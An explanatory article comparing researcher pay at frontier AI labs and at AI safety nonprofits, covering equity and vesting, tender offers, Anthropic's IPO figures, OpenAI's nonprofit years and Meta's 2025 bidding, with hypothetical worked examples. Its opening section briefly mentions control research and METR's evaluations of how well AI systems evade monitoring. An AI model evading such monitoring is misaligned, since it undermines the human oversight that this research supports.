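# Salary competition between frontier AI labs and AI safety nonprofits for researchers

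## How AI safety researchers are employed and paid

AI safety researchers study how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm, and build and test ways to prevent it. Some work on alignment, which is training models to do what their developers and users intend. Others work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer, or on control, the design of safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get around them. Many run evaluations. For example, staff at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measure what AI systems can do on their own and how well they can evade monitoring. AI companies and government bodies use the results, according to METR's *Careers* page.

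Nearly all of this work takes skills that the companies building AI also want. Someone who can find out why a training run made a model deceptive can usually help make the next model more capable. An organization that hires for safety therefore competes with every company that hires for anything in AI. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough estimates of pay in that market, from about $50,000 a year for a postdoc to over $30 million for a superstar at a lab.

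### Who employs them, and who pays

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Their money comes from investors and customers, though some also have a formal public mission. Anthropic, for instance, is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. It can still pay its staff in stock.

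Safety nonprofits, such as METR and Redwood Research, are charities outside the labs whose staff research or evaluate risks from AI. Most of their funding comes from foundation grants and gifts from rich individuals. One of the largest funders has been Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025 and gets its money mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

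Government institutes do similar work with public money. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tests advanced models for the British government. Universities pay professors, postdocs and doctoral students from tuition, state funding and research grants. Grants for university safety research often come from the same foundations that support the nonprofits, so a private donor can cover the cost of a doctoral student on a university's payroll.

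Of these employers, only the labs can pay in shares. In November 2026, about 5,300 Anthropic employees together held a reported $232 billion in equity (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). The average is about $44 million each, but it is a poor guide to what a recent hire holds.

### Four years of pay at an invented lab

Ruth, a hypothetical researcher, joins a hypothetical lab that has not yet listed on a stock market. In this illustrative example, her base salary, the fixed cash wage, is $350,000 a year. She also gets a $35,000 annual bonus, a cash payment that usually depends on her performance or the company's. She does not get a signing bonus, a single payment that some employers make for joining.

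The rest of her offer is equity, which means shares, or rights to shares, that an employer gives as pay. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to hand over one share later at no charge. A stock option is a right to buy one share at a fixed price, called the strike price. Ruth gets 12,000 RSUs and 12,000 options when a share is worth $50, which is also her strike price. If the share price later falls to $20, each RSU is still worth $20, but she would have to pay $50 for a $20 share to exercise an option. If the price rises to $120, each RSU is worth $120 and exercising an option gains her $70.

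Ruth does not own any of this equity until it vests. The usual startup vesting schedule runs for four years with a one-year cliff, which means that nothing vests for 12 months, then a quarter vests at once, and the rest vests in small steps. If Ruth resigned after 11 months, she would leave with her cash pay and no equity. On her first anniversary she has 3,000 vested RSUs and 3,000 vested options, and another 250 of each vest every month after that.

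Startups have used the one-year vesting cliff for decades to retain staff. Walker (2025) reports in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* that OpenAI has now dropped it. Walker guesses that OpenAI would rather have a new hire leave after six months with a considerable sum than lose that person to a rival at the outset.

Total compensation is base salary, bonus and the value of the shares earned in a year. The table shows Ruth's total compensation before tax, with each year's equity valued at the year-end share price and each option valued at the share price minus the strike price.

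| Year | Share price at year end | 3,000 RSUs | 3,000 options | Cash pay | Total compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80 | $240,000 | $90,000 | $385,000 | $715,000 |
| 2 | $100 | $300,000 | $150,000 | $385,000 | $835,000 |
| 3 | $130 | $390,000 | $240,000 | $385,000 | $1,015,000 |
| 4 | $120 | $360,000 | $210,000 | $385,000 | $955,000 |

At the starting share price, the same package would have been worth $535,000 a year, with the options adding nothing. The lab never raised Ruth's salary, so the whole difference came from the share price.

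Much of this wealth is on paper, because a private company's shares do not trade on an exchange. To sell, Ruth has to wait for a tender offer, an organized sale in which investors or the company itself buy shares from staff at a set price. One comes at the end of her second year, and she sells 2,000 shares at $100 each, for $200,000 before tax. Her lab lets only staff with two years' service sell, the same condition OpenAI set for a sale in 2025, according to Fortune (2025). By June 2026, OpenAI had held at least eight of these sales in five years, worth more than $9 billion to employees, according to HR Reporter's *AI liquidity*, which cites the news site The Information. A sale of about $7 billion followed in August, according to 李's *IPO前再套现*.

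Selling early has its own risk. The August 2026 sale valued OpenAI at $852 billion. A year before, Fortune had reported that the Japanese investor SoftBank bought $1 billion of employees' shares at a valuation of $300 billion. (The price of a single share rose by less than those totals suggest, since OpenAI issued new shares in between.)

Suppose a safety nonprofit offers Ruth a job just after her tender offer. If she left, she would forfeit the unvested half of her grant, which consists of 6,000 RSUs worth $600,000 at that day's price and 6,000 options worth another $300,000. To keep her vested options, she would have to pay the lab $300,000 to exercise them. Companies often give departing employees about 90 days to do this. A nonprofit that recruits from a lab therefore has to compete with the equity a researcher would forfeit as well as with next year's pay.

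Ruth stays at the lab, which lists on a stock exchange halfway through her fourth year. Its shares reach $150, but she cannot sell at that price because of a lock-up, in which a company's insiders and employees agree not to sell for a set period after a listing, most often 180 days. When her lock-up ends, the price is $120.

Anthropic listed in November 2026, and its lock-up ends in stages, according to prospectus terms reported in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). On the first trading day, current and former employees and consultants, along with directors and officers other than the founders, could sell a combined total of up to 315 million shares. Four more blocks of 303 million to 353 million shares, which include other holders' stock, can be sold between December 15 and February 2, and another 1.7 billion shares after the annual results. The stock opened at $111.50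 and closed on November 20 at $88.30, so employees' shares lost about a fifth of their opening value within days, while most of the company's stock was still under lock-up.

Researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta receive publicly traded shares, which they can generally sell soon after vesting.

### Why a charity cannot issue shares

A share is a claim on a company's profits and property, and a charity has no owners who could hold one. According to Public Counsel's *Guide to Forming a Charitable, Tax-Exempt, Nonprofit Corporation in California* (2025), nobody owns shares in a nonprofit corporation or an interest in its property in California, METR's home state. Its earnings go back into its work, and if it closes, anything left after its debts must go to another public benefit organization. Federal tax law also bars any part of a charity's net earnings from benefiting a private shareholder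 or individual, according to the IRS guidance *Inurement/private benefit*.

A charity cannot distribute profits, but it can pay reasonable salaries and bonuses, because pay for work is an expense. METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" and matches retirement contributions in full, up to 8% of salary.

Even if a nonprofit matched Ruth's base salary, it would pay her only $1.4 million over four years, while the lab's total in the table is $3.52 million. The gap is $530,000 a year, nearly all of it equity. If the lab's shares had stayed at $50, the gap would have been $185,000 a year. Nobody could have known on the day of the offer which figure to plan for.

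A nonprofit that tries to close the pay gap with cash must raise every extra dollar from its donors. A lab can instead grant shares, which requires no cash at the time. Its existing shareholders bear the cost because each then owns a smaller percentage of the company, and the researcher gets cash later from whoever buys the shares.

### OpenAI's years on donated money

Elon Musk and other well-known technology figures founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and recruited several of its researchers from Google and Facebook. US charities have to disclose what they pay their leading staff. *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations* (Metz, 2018) reported, from OpenAI's filing for 2016, that it had paid its top researcher, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million.

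ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page, which reproduces data from the tax filings, confirms the figure. It lists $1,900,000 for Sutskever in 2016 and a further $12,282 in other compensation. That was about a sixth of everything OpenAI spent that year, when donors supplied 99.8% of its revenue. But the figure is a bad guide to typical pay at nonprofits, even at OpenAI. The 2016 sums included signing bonuses, as Metz noted, and Sutskever's pay dropped to $748,908 in 2017 and $175,000 in 2018. Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, earned $175,000 in 2016.

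Sutskever told Metz that he had turned down offers worth several times his $1.9 million pay, and that others had done the same. Metz also pointed out that OpenAI could not offer stock options, so its tax filings probably understated what such researchers could earn elsewhere. Some researchers soon left OpenAI. Ian Goodfellow, who made over $800,000 in 2016, returned to Google after 11 months. Andrej Karpathy left for Tesla, and Pieter Abbeel and two colleagues left to start a robotics company. Metz did not report their reasons, and money may not have been the main one.

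In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. It needed billions of dollars for computing and wanted to "attract employees with startup-like equity" (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap, and anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment. Employees had to sign an agreement that the company's mission came ahead of their financial stake.

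Most of the nonprofit's staff moved to the for-profit arm at once, and the move is visible in the filings on ProPublica. In 2019 Sutskever received $29,167 from the nonprofit, equal to two months of the old $175,000 salary, and $234,274 from related organizations. The nonprofit's wage bill, excluding executives, fell from $12.2 million in 2018 to under $0.4 million in 2020. In October 2025 the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, and all its stockholders, including the nonprofit, now share proportionally in any rise in its value, according to OpenAI.

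Other charities can also own a company that issues shares. This would help most safety nonprofits little, because shares have value only if people expect the company to make a profit or be sold, and people have no reason to expect either from a group that publishes its research for free.

### What each side has to decide

A nonprofit director who wants to hire Ruth must decide how much of the $530,000 to cover. This depends on her mission discount, the pay a person gives up to work for a cause they value, measured in dollars or as a share of their best alternative offer. If Ruth would come for her base salary alone, anything the nonprofit pays above it could have gone toward another hire.

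For a whole field of candidates, the director needs to know the supply elasticity, which is the percentage increase in the number of people willing to take a job when its pay rises by 1%. At an elasticity of 2, a 10% raise increases that number by about 20%. At 0.2, the same raise increases it by only about 2%, and nearly all of the extra money goes to people who would have taken the job anyway.

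Ruth has to estimate what the lab's offer is worth to her, given that she would forfeit part of it by leaving early and cannot choose when to sell her equity. Then she has to decide how large a pay cut she can accept for the sake of a nonprofit's mission, and for how many years.

A donor to an AI safety nonprofit is paying for researcher-years, where a researcher-year is one year of full-time work by one researcher. Its full cost is everything the employer spends to obtain it: salary, payroll taxes, benefits, computing, office, management and recruitment. The donor must judge whether the next million dollars would produce more good research by raising pay for the people the nonprofit most needs to keep or by hiring additional staff, and whether to spend it this year or save it.

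## Putting a value on a frontier lab's offer

Ruth cannot predict the lab's share price, but she needs a figure to compare with a nonprofit's salary. The safest method is to start with the money the lab has promised and add the uncertain parts one at a time, so she can see which part of the total is guesswork.

### Cash, then one year of vesting

Ruth's base salary of $350,000 and expected bonus of $35,000 come to $385,000. If the bonus is only a target, she should count the bonus that the lab's staff usually receive. She should also work from her own offer letter, since base pay varies widely within a single company. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI advertised robotics jobs with base salaries from $177,000 to $500,000, before equity, according to LADbible's *OpenAI London employees get an average of £2.3m per person each year* (2026).

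The next component is the equity that vests in one year, valued at the share price on the day of the grant. Ruth's RSUs are worth $600,000 at that price, or $150,000 a year, and her options add nothing yet. That brings her total to $535,000 a year.

Some labs quote equity only as a dollar sum. Ruth should then ask how many shares she will get and what share price the lab used. Investors in a private company usually buy preferred shares, which give them first claim on the money if someone buys the company cheaply. Employees usually get common shares, which can be worth less. A lab that converts at the investors' price therefore makes its grant look bigger than it is. Ruth also needs the vesting schedule. If only 10% of her RSUs vested in the first year, that year's equity would be worth $60,000, not $150,000.

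### What the equity might become

Suppose Ruth thinks three share prices are equally likely by the time a year's equity vests: $10, $40 and $100. She chose them to average $50, today's price. Investors who pay $50 have already allowed for the growth they expect, so if her forecast averaged $150, she would be assuming that she knows better than they do. She can test her confidence by asking whether she would put her own savings into the lab at $50 a share.

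| Share price at vesting | 3,000 RSUs | 3,000 options, before exercise cost | Exercise cost | Year's equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $30,000 | $0 | $0 | $30,000 |
| $40 | $120,000 | $0 | $0 | $120,000 |
| $100 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $150,000 | $450,000 |
| Average | $150,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |

The options are worthless at two of the three prices, but they still add an average of $50,000 a year because Ruth gains if the price rises and doesn't have to exercise them if it falls. This raises her estimate to $585,000. Leaving out the exercise cost would have made the options look twice as valuable.

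### Tax, risk and leaving early

US tax law treats the full value of an RSU as wages when the employee receives the share, and the gain on an ordinary option as wages when the employee exercises it. Incentive stock options follow different rules and have tax advantages. If federal and state taxes take 45% of each extra dollar Ruth earns, she keeps $110,000 of her average $200,000 in equity.

At a private lab, she may also owe the tax before she can sell any shares. If she exercised a year's options at a share price of $100, she would pay the lab $150,000 and owe $67,500 in tax on her gain. She would have spent $217,500 on shares that she might not be able to sell for years.

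The outcomes behind the $110,000 average also range widely, from $16,500 if the price falls to $10 to $247,500 if it reaches $100. Ruth's salary depends on the same company, so she could lose her job and most of her savings at the same time. Fore reports in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Anthropic asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. If that happened to Ruth's stock, she would be left with her $385,000 in cash pay, before tax.

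To account for the equity's risk, she can ask herself what guaranteed sum she would accept in its place. Suppose her answer is $80,000 a year after tax. This is a personal judgment, and someone with children and no savings might say $50,000. The discount for risk should be smaller if the lab holds regular tender offers. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026, according to HR Reporter. The discount should be smaller still at a listed lab, where employees can sell vested shares and buy something safer.

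Last, Ruth adjusts for the chance that she leaves early. She thinks there is a 10% chance that she will quit or lose her job before her first anniversary, when nothing has vested, so she cuts the first year's $80,000 to $72,000. Later years don't need a similar cut because her equity then vests monthly. If she left after two years, she would lose half the grant, but she also wouldn't have to do the work that half pays for.

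In the first year, the lab offers her $91,250 more after tax than a nonprofit that matches her base salary, with $72,000 of that in equity and $19,250 in bonus. To make up the difference, the nonprofit would have to pay her about $166,000 more before tax, for a salary of about $516,000. The lab ended up paying her an average of $880,000 a year, but she had no good reason to count on that.

### What Anthropic spends per employee

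Anthropic had to publish figures before it went public. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that the company spent $1.7 billion on employee compensation in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per employee per month. At that rate, each employee costs about $1.28 million a year.

This number means little unless we know how much of it is stock. The company's other results for the quarter allow a rough estimate. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, and an adjusted operating margin of 15%, which excludes stock-based pay and $2 billion in charges for a program that matches employees' donations. A 15% margin on $17 billion is a profit of $2.55 billion, about $3.1 billion better than the actual result. The donation charges account for $2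 billion of that difference, so stock-based pay was probably about $1.1 billion.

If the $1.7 billion includes this stock cost, Anthropic spent about $600 million on salaries, bonuses and benefits. The yearly average per employee was then about $450,000 in cash and benefits, plus $830,000 in stock. If the $1.7 billion excludes stock, the combined cost was about $2.8 billion, or $2.1 million per employee per year. The lower total is more plausible, because the higher one implies that cash pay and benefits average nearly $1.3 million across the entire workforce, including sales and administrative staff. The note on stock-based compensation in the prospectus should show which total is correct.

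Even with the $830,000 figure, a candidate would not know what employees received. Under accounting rules, companies generally value a grant on the day they make it and spread that cost over the vesting period. An RSU that Anthropic granted when a share was worth $10 costs $10 in its accounts, even if the employee ends up with a share worth $83. Many private companies also make their RSUs conditional on a listing or sale, and they don't record the cost of those RSUs until one happens.

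### The $43.9 million average

Anthropic (2026) sold its shares to the public at $83 each. From the final prospectus, EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) worked out what its employees' outstanding awards were worth at that price:

| | Shares | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| Options | 1.774 billion | $147.3 billion |
| RSUs | 1.027 billion | $85.2 billion |
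| Total | 2.801 billion | $232.5 billion |

Divided among about 5,300 employees, that is a gross average of about $43.9 million each. Exercising all the options, at an average price of $2.91, would cost about $5.2 billion and reduce the average to $42.9 million before tax.

The $43.9 million figure covers awards that Anthropic made over several years to everyone from its earliest engineers to last month's hires in sales, so it does not show what anyone earns in a year. Most of the value comes from the rise in the share price since the awards were made. The figure also includes stock that employees do not yet own. None of the RSUs had met their service condition by November 19, so anyone who quit that day would have lost theirs. The figure excludes any shares that employees already held outright.

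The average also does not describe a typical holding. The prospectus gives totals for the company but does not show how they are distributed among employees. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026), citing CNBC, reports that at least 400 early hires were set to be worth $100 million or more each. Together they would account for at least $40 billion, and possibly much more.

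The value of the average holding also depends heavily on the date. On November 10, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) estimated that the company's shares would sell for between $70 and $78. The price reached $115.10 on the first day of trading, which put the average holding at $60.8 million, about $17 million more than at the listing price.

The same awards show how much accounting cost can differ from what employees receive. If the RSUs vest evenly over four years, staff will receive about $21 billion of stock a year at the listing price. That is nearly five times the estimated stock cost of $4.4 billion a year ($1.1 billion a quarter), even though that estimate also includes options.

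### OpenAI's London accounts

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but has not published a prospectus, and in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would not go public that year. But its British subsidiary has to file accounts. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports staff costs of £258 million for an average of 110 employees, or about £2.3 million ($3.1 million) each. The total included £87.3 million in wages and salaries, or about £794,000 per employee, and £168 million in share-based pay, or about £1.5 million per employee.

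The wage figure of about $1.05 million is surprisingly high, at more than twice the top base salary in OpenAI's robotics advertisements. It probably includes large cash payments on top of base salary, though this can't be confirmed from the totals alone. The figure suggests that average cash pay at a lab can be well above what its job advertisements imply, so Anthropic's advertisements may also understate its cash pay.

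OpenAI's London office is a poor sample of the company as a whole. It is the company's largest research center outside the United States, and it also has sales, marketing and government affairs teams, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026). The same article gives the average for the year before as £1.1 million. With so few people, a few senior hires or large grants can change the average substantially. According to LADbible, the Guardian found a wide gap between the highest and lowest earners, with researchers at the top.

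### The same grant in 2023 and after the listing

Two hypothetical Anthropic researchers, Omar and Lena, each get RSUs with a nominal value of $400,000, vesting over four years. Omar joined in 2023, and Lena joins just after the listing. The table uses $2.91 as Omar's starting price, which is the average exercise price of all Anthropic's outstanding options. That average includes later grants, so the real price in 2023 was probably lower and the example probably understates his gain.

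| | Omar, 2023 | Lena, after the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal grant | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Share price at grant | $2.91 | $83 |
| Number of RSUs | 137,457 | 4,819 |
| Value of the full grant at $83 | $11.4 million | $400,000 |
| Value vesting each year at $83 | $2.85 million | $100,000 |

The two offer letters could be identical apart from the date and the number of shares. For the same dollar amount, Omar received rights to 28 times as many shares as Lena, and he held those rights while the price rose. Lena's grant starts from the higher price. If they had received options instead, Omar could pay $400,000 to exercise his and come out $11 million ahead, while Lena would gain nothing until the price went above $83.

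For Lena to do as well as Omar, the share price would have to reach about $2,370. At that price, Anthropic would be worth about $43 trillion, up from about $1.5 trillion at its listing price, even if it issued no more shares. That is more than eight times Fore's figure of $5.12 trillion for Apple, the largest listed company at the time.

Lena may still do well, but since the listing, a nonprofit researcher who expects Anthropic's stock to rise can buy shares too. Lena's advantage is that she gets four years' worth of shares at the starting price without putting up any money. If the price doubles in her first year, the value of her remaining grant doubles too. If it collapses, she can look for another job with a new grant.

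Some Anthropic employees are millionaires, but that doesn't put every candidate out of a nonprofit's reach. To recruit Omar, a nonprofit has to compete with stock that vests at $2.85 million a year, at least until his grant runs out in 2027. To recruit someone weighing the offer Lena got, it has to compete with $100,000 a year in stock, plus any difference in cash pay.

Few people at Anthropic are in Omar's position. The company grew from 85 employees to 300 during 2023, according to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*, so people who had joined by then can make up no more than about 6% of its current staff. Later hires have made money too, but returns fall quickly the later someone joined. Someone whose grant used the share price from the May 2026 round, when investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, had gained at most about 55% by the time of the listing.

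### Common errors in reading pay figures

- Taking the mean for the median. Suppose five employees hold $2 million, $4 million, $8 million, $26 million and $180 million in stock. The mean is $44 million, close to Anthropic's, but the median is $8 million and four of the five are below the mean. A candidate should ask what the lab offers people at the same level who join this month.

- Taking the headline grant for a year's pay. Ruth's $600,000 in RSUs is worth $150,000 a year at the grant price. The same applies to the enormous offers that Meta reportedly made to star researchers in 2025, which covered several years.

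- Taking accounting cost for pay. Besides using old share prices, some accounting methods charge most of a grant's cost early. Under one common method, a company treats a grant that vests in four yearly installments as four separate grants. It charges all of the first installment in the first year, along with half of the second, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth. This adds up to 52% of the cost, although only 25% of the shares have vested. A lab that has just hired many people can therefore report a much higher cost per employee than those employees receive.

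- Taking all staff for safety researchers. OpenAI's British subsidiary attributed £117.8 million of its 2025 costs to research and development, less than half of what it spent on staff, as Ingham reports. None of the company totals separates safety researchers from other researchers, or researchers from lawyers. A nonprofit that wants to know what it is up against will learn more from three candidates who are willing to share their offer letters.

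## The 2025 bidding for top researchers and what it did to ordinary pay

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to catch up with other frontier labs by hiring their best researchers, and news outlets reported offers of $100 million, $200 million and $1.5 billion. Meta disputes several of these figures, and it made its largest offers to a few people who would build its models or lead the teams that did. Someone hiring a safety researcher mainly needs to know how much of this money reached ordinary staff.

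### Meta's offers

Labs were already bidding for each other's staff before Meta's campaign. By early June 2025, some top OpenAI researchers could earn more than $10 million a year, according to Nolan's *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (2025). OpenAI had reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million and extra equity worth $20 million or more to stop people from joining Safe Superintelligence, the startup Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI. Google DeepMind reportedly used noncompete clauses that made some departing researchers wait six to 12 months before joining a rival, while they were paid their normal salaries.

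Meta set up its superintelligence group in June 2025, after its Llama 4 model got a lukewarm reception. On June 17, Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says Meta Offered OpenAI Staffers $100 Million Bonuses* (2025) reported Sam Altman's claim that Meta had offered his employees signing bonuses of up to $100 million, with even higher annual pay.

Shibu's *Meta's Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is 'Being Dishonest'* (2025) reports that Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told his staff that Altman was "being dishonest." Siegler quotes Bosworth as saying that Meta paid a premium for a small number of leadership roles, that the $100 million was not a signing bonus, and that OpenAI was making counter-offers. Fortune's *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water* (2025) reports that Beyer, one of three researchers who left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta, called the figure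 "fake news" in his own case. But Siegler also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had offered $100 million packages to some people. All of this could be true if Meta offered a few people about $100 million in total pay, mostly in stock.

In July 2025, Meta hired Ruoming Pang, who had led the team building Apple's AI models. Bloomberg first reported a package worth tens of millions of dollars a year, then one of more than $200 million over several years. Meta confirmed the hire, but the pay figure comes from unnamed sources, according to Shibu's *Meta Is Reportedly Paying an Apple Engineer Over $200 Million* (2025). Shares made up the largest part of such packages, and much of the money depended on performance targets and years of service, according to TipRanks' summary of Bloomberg's report. Reuters' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously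 led Apple's models team* reported in February 2026 that Pang had moved to OpenAI after about seven months, so he probably collected only a small part of the $200 million, though OpenAI may have made up for some of what he lost.

The largest reported offer was to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab. In August 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had offered him up to $1.5 billion over six years, assuming top bonuses and exceptional stock performance, and that he had turned it down. Meta called the description of the offer "inaccurate and ridiculous," according to NewsNation's *Meta hires AI researcher after earlier $1.5B offer was rejected, disputed*. Tulloch joined Meta a few months later on undisclosed terms.

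In September 2026, Andrew Tulloch told colleagues that he was leaving Meta. His reasons were unclear, according to Albergotti's *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026), which also reported that he had delayed his departure until Meta launched its new models. He had refused an earlier Meta offer reportedly worth more than $1 billion, according to 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), although Kabir describes it as the package that recruited him. The pay he later accepted is not public.

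| Reported figure | What it described | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Signing bonuses for OpenAI staff | Claimed by Altman; disputed by Meta |
| $100 million | Total packages for some recruits | Reported; not confirmed by Meta |
| Over $200 million, several years | Pang's package | Hire confirmed; pay only reported |
| Up to $300 million, four years | Packages for a few top recruits | Reported; denied by Meta |
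| Up to $1.5 billion, six years | Tulloch's first offer | Reported; disputed by Meta; refused |

Wired reported the $300 million figure, and a Meta spokesman called it false, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Most Meta researchers earned far less. Lutz's *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* (2025) gives a median of about $400,000 a year for research scientists and says stock and bonuses can double or triple a technical employee's base salary. Even tripled, that median would be $1.2 million a year. A $300 million package over four years pays $75 million a year, more than 60 times as much.

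### How OpenAI and Anthropic responded

OpenAI raised pay for a much larger group. In August 2025, Altman announced special bonuses for about 1,000 employees, roughly a third of its workforce, to be paid quarterly over two years. Top researchers would get several million dollars and engineers hundreds of thousands, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Announces Quarterly Bonuses To 1,000 Employees Amid GPT-5 Rollout*. Most recipients worked in applied engineering, scaling and safety, according to People Matters, citing The Verge.

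These bonuses matter more to a safety nonprofit than Pang's package does because they went to people the nonprofit might want to hire. A safety engineer who got $400,000 in eight equal payments, for example, would earn an extra $200,000 a year until about the middle of 2027. If she left in December 2026, she would probably give up only the last two or three payments, worth $100,000 to $150,000.

OpenAI also let new hires earn equity sooner. It cut its vesting cliff from 12 months to six in April 2025 and abolished it in December, according to Nusca's *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025). The change was meant to let new employees take risks without fear of losing their job before they owned any shares. xAI had loosened its vesting rules that summer.

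At a lab with no vesting cliff, Ruth would not have to reduce the value of her first year's equity from $80,000 to $72,000 to account for the chance that she leaves early. The lab's offer would be worth $8,000 more to her, but she would also lose less by quitting. After six months she would own 1,500 RSUs, worth $75,000 at the starting price, whereas under the old rule she would own none. A nonprofit could then hire her without waiting for her first anniversary.

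Walker doubts that most startups will follow OpenAI, but the change may spread among companies that compete for the same staff. Zaheer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of the pay-data site Levels.fyi, told HR Grapevine (2025) that companies under more competitive pressure were dropping the vesting cliff. Some investors have privately complained that large equity awards at AI startups reduce their returns.

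Anthropic refused to bid for individuals. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a mid-2025 podcast interview that he had told all staff the company would not "compromise our compensation principles" to respond to outside offers (Shibu, *'We Don't Negotiate'*, 2025). Anthropic assigns each candidate a level and does not negotiate it, because Amodei considers negotiation unfair (Fortune, 2025).

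This policy makes it expensive to match even one outside offer, because everyone at the same level must get the same raise. If 100 people share a level and one gets an offer worth $1 million a year more, matching it would cost $100 million a year.

Amodei said many Anthropic employees stayed because of the company's mission, but they also had a strong financial reason to stay. Anthropic was then close to raising money at a valuation of $170 billion, and by May 2026 investors valued it at $965 billion. Existing shares rose by less than the company's valuation, but an employee who turned down Meta may still have made more money by staying. These employees' decisions are therefore weak evidence that they would accept much lower pay for the mission.

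If Anthropic still follows this policy, a nonprofit's offer to an Anthropic employee is unlikely to start a bidding war. OpenAI has shown that it will make counter-offers, at least to people it badly wants to keep.

### How many recent hires stayed

The venture capital firm SignalFire compared retention at the labs in its 2025 *State of Talent Report*. It looked at employees hired over the previous two years and calculated how many had stayed, according to Nolan:

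| Company | Retention rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

SignalFire published these figures before Meta's summer offers, so they do not show whether the offers or the responses worked. They also cover staff in general, and safety researchers might leave more or less often than their colleagues.

The comparison may also favor companies that hired most of their staff recently. If two labs each lose 20% of their employees every year, a lab that hired everyone six months ago still has about 89% of them, while one that hired everyone two years ago has only 64%. Anthropic was growing very fast, so some of its lead over Meta could come from this effect unless SignalFire adjusted for time since hiring.

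SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way, and almost 11 times more likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic. If these ratios compare the number of moves, they partly reflect company size, since a bigger company has more people who could leave, but only a very large difference in size would explain a ratio of 11 to 1. Anthropic was evidently attractive to engineers before Meta's campaign, though it is unclear from these figures how much of that was due to its mission and how much to its stock.

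### Why a lab might pay one person $50 million

Epoch AI explains these sums with the "superstar effect," an idea from the economist Sherwin Rosen. Small differences in ability can produce huge differences in pay when one person's work reaches a very large market and several less able people cannot replace that person.

The first condition clearly holds at a frontier lab. One improvement to a model can benefit hundreds of millions of users. Large computing budgets have a similar effect. If a lab spends $5 billion a year on computing for experiments, and one researcher's choice of experiments makes that computing 1% more productive, the gain is worth about $50 million a year. At a nonprofit that spends $2 million a year on computing, the same 1% is worth $20,000.

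The second condition is less certain. Epoch AI argues that labs have too little computing power to test every idea, so extra researchers cannot make up for poor choices. In its example, a lab can run ten large experiments at once. A superstar gets useful insights from three, and a very good researcher from two. Adding more very good researchers does not help much because they all learn from the same two.

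The example depends on this overlap. Suppose instead that each very good researcher has a 20% chance of learning something from any given experiment, independently of the others. Two of them would together learn from an average of 3.6 experiments out of ten, more than the superstar's three. Real researchers probably fall between these extremes, because they read the same papers and share many hunches but have different skills. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has no good way to measure researcher quality.

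Even if a researcher is worth $50 million a year to one lab, the lab doesn't have to pay that much unless someone else bids. The leading labs already had large budgets and many users before June 2025. One change that summer was that Meta, which was behind and had plenty of money, started bidding for their staff. Epoch AI suggests other reasons for the high pay: top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that rivals have not run, many of them manage teams, and labs may overestimate how much researcher quality matters. Its estimate of superstar pay comes from news reports, so the uncertainty about Meta's offers affects it too.

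A lab's best safety researcher could also meet both conditions, since a better safeguard can protect every user of the lab's models. A nonprofit's research could reach as many people if several labs adopted it, but the nonprofit would earn no revenue from those users that it could use to pay the researcher. None of the nine-figure offers described here was for safety research at Meta.

### How high offers spread

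Counter-offers can spread high pay, but employers do not always make them. Apple did not try to match Meta's offer to Pang, according to TipRanks. Labs competing for someone often have to cover more than future pay. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Meta's 2025 offers compensated recruits for equity they would forfeit at their old employers. After her tender offer, Ruth would forfeit equity worth $900,000 by leaving. A rival lab could replace it with its own shares, while a nonprofit would need $900,000 in cash.

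The bidding's effect on ordinary pay within a lab depends on how the lab sets pay. OpenAI gave bonuses to about 1,000 people, while Anthropic paid by fixed levels, so one person's outside offer didn't directly raise anyone's pay. A lab with fixed levels can still raise pay at every level, and its managers have more reason to do so when many employees are getting better offers.

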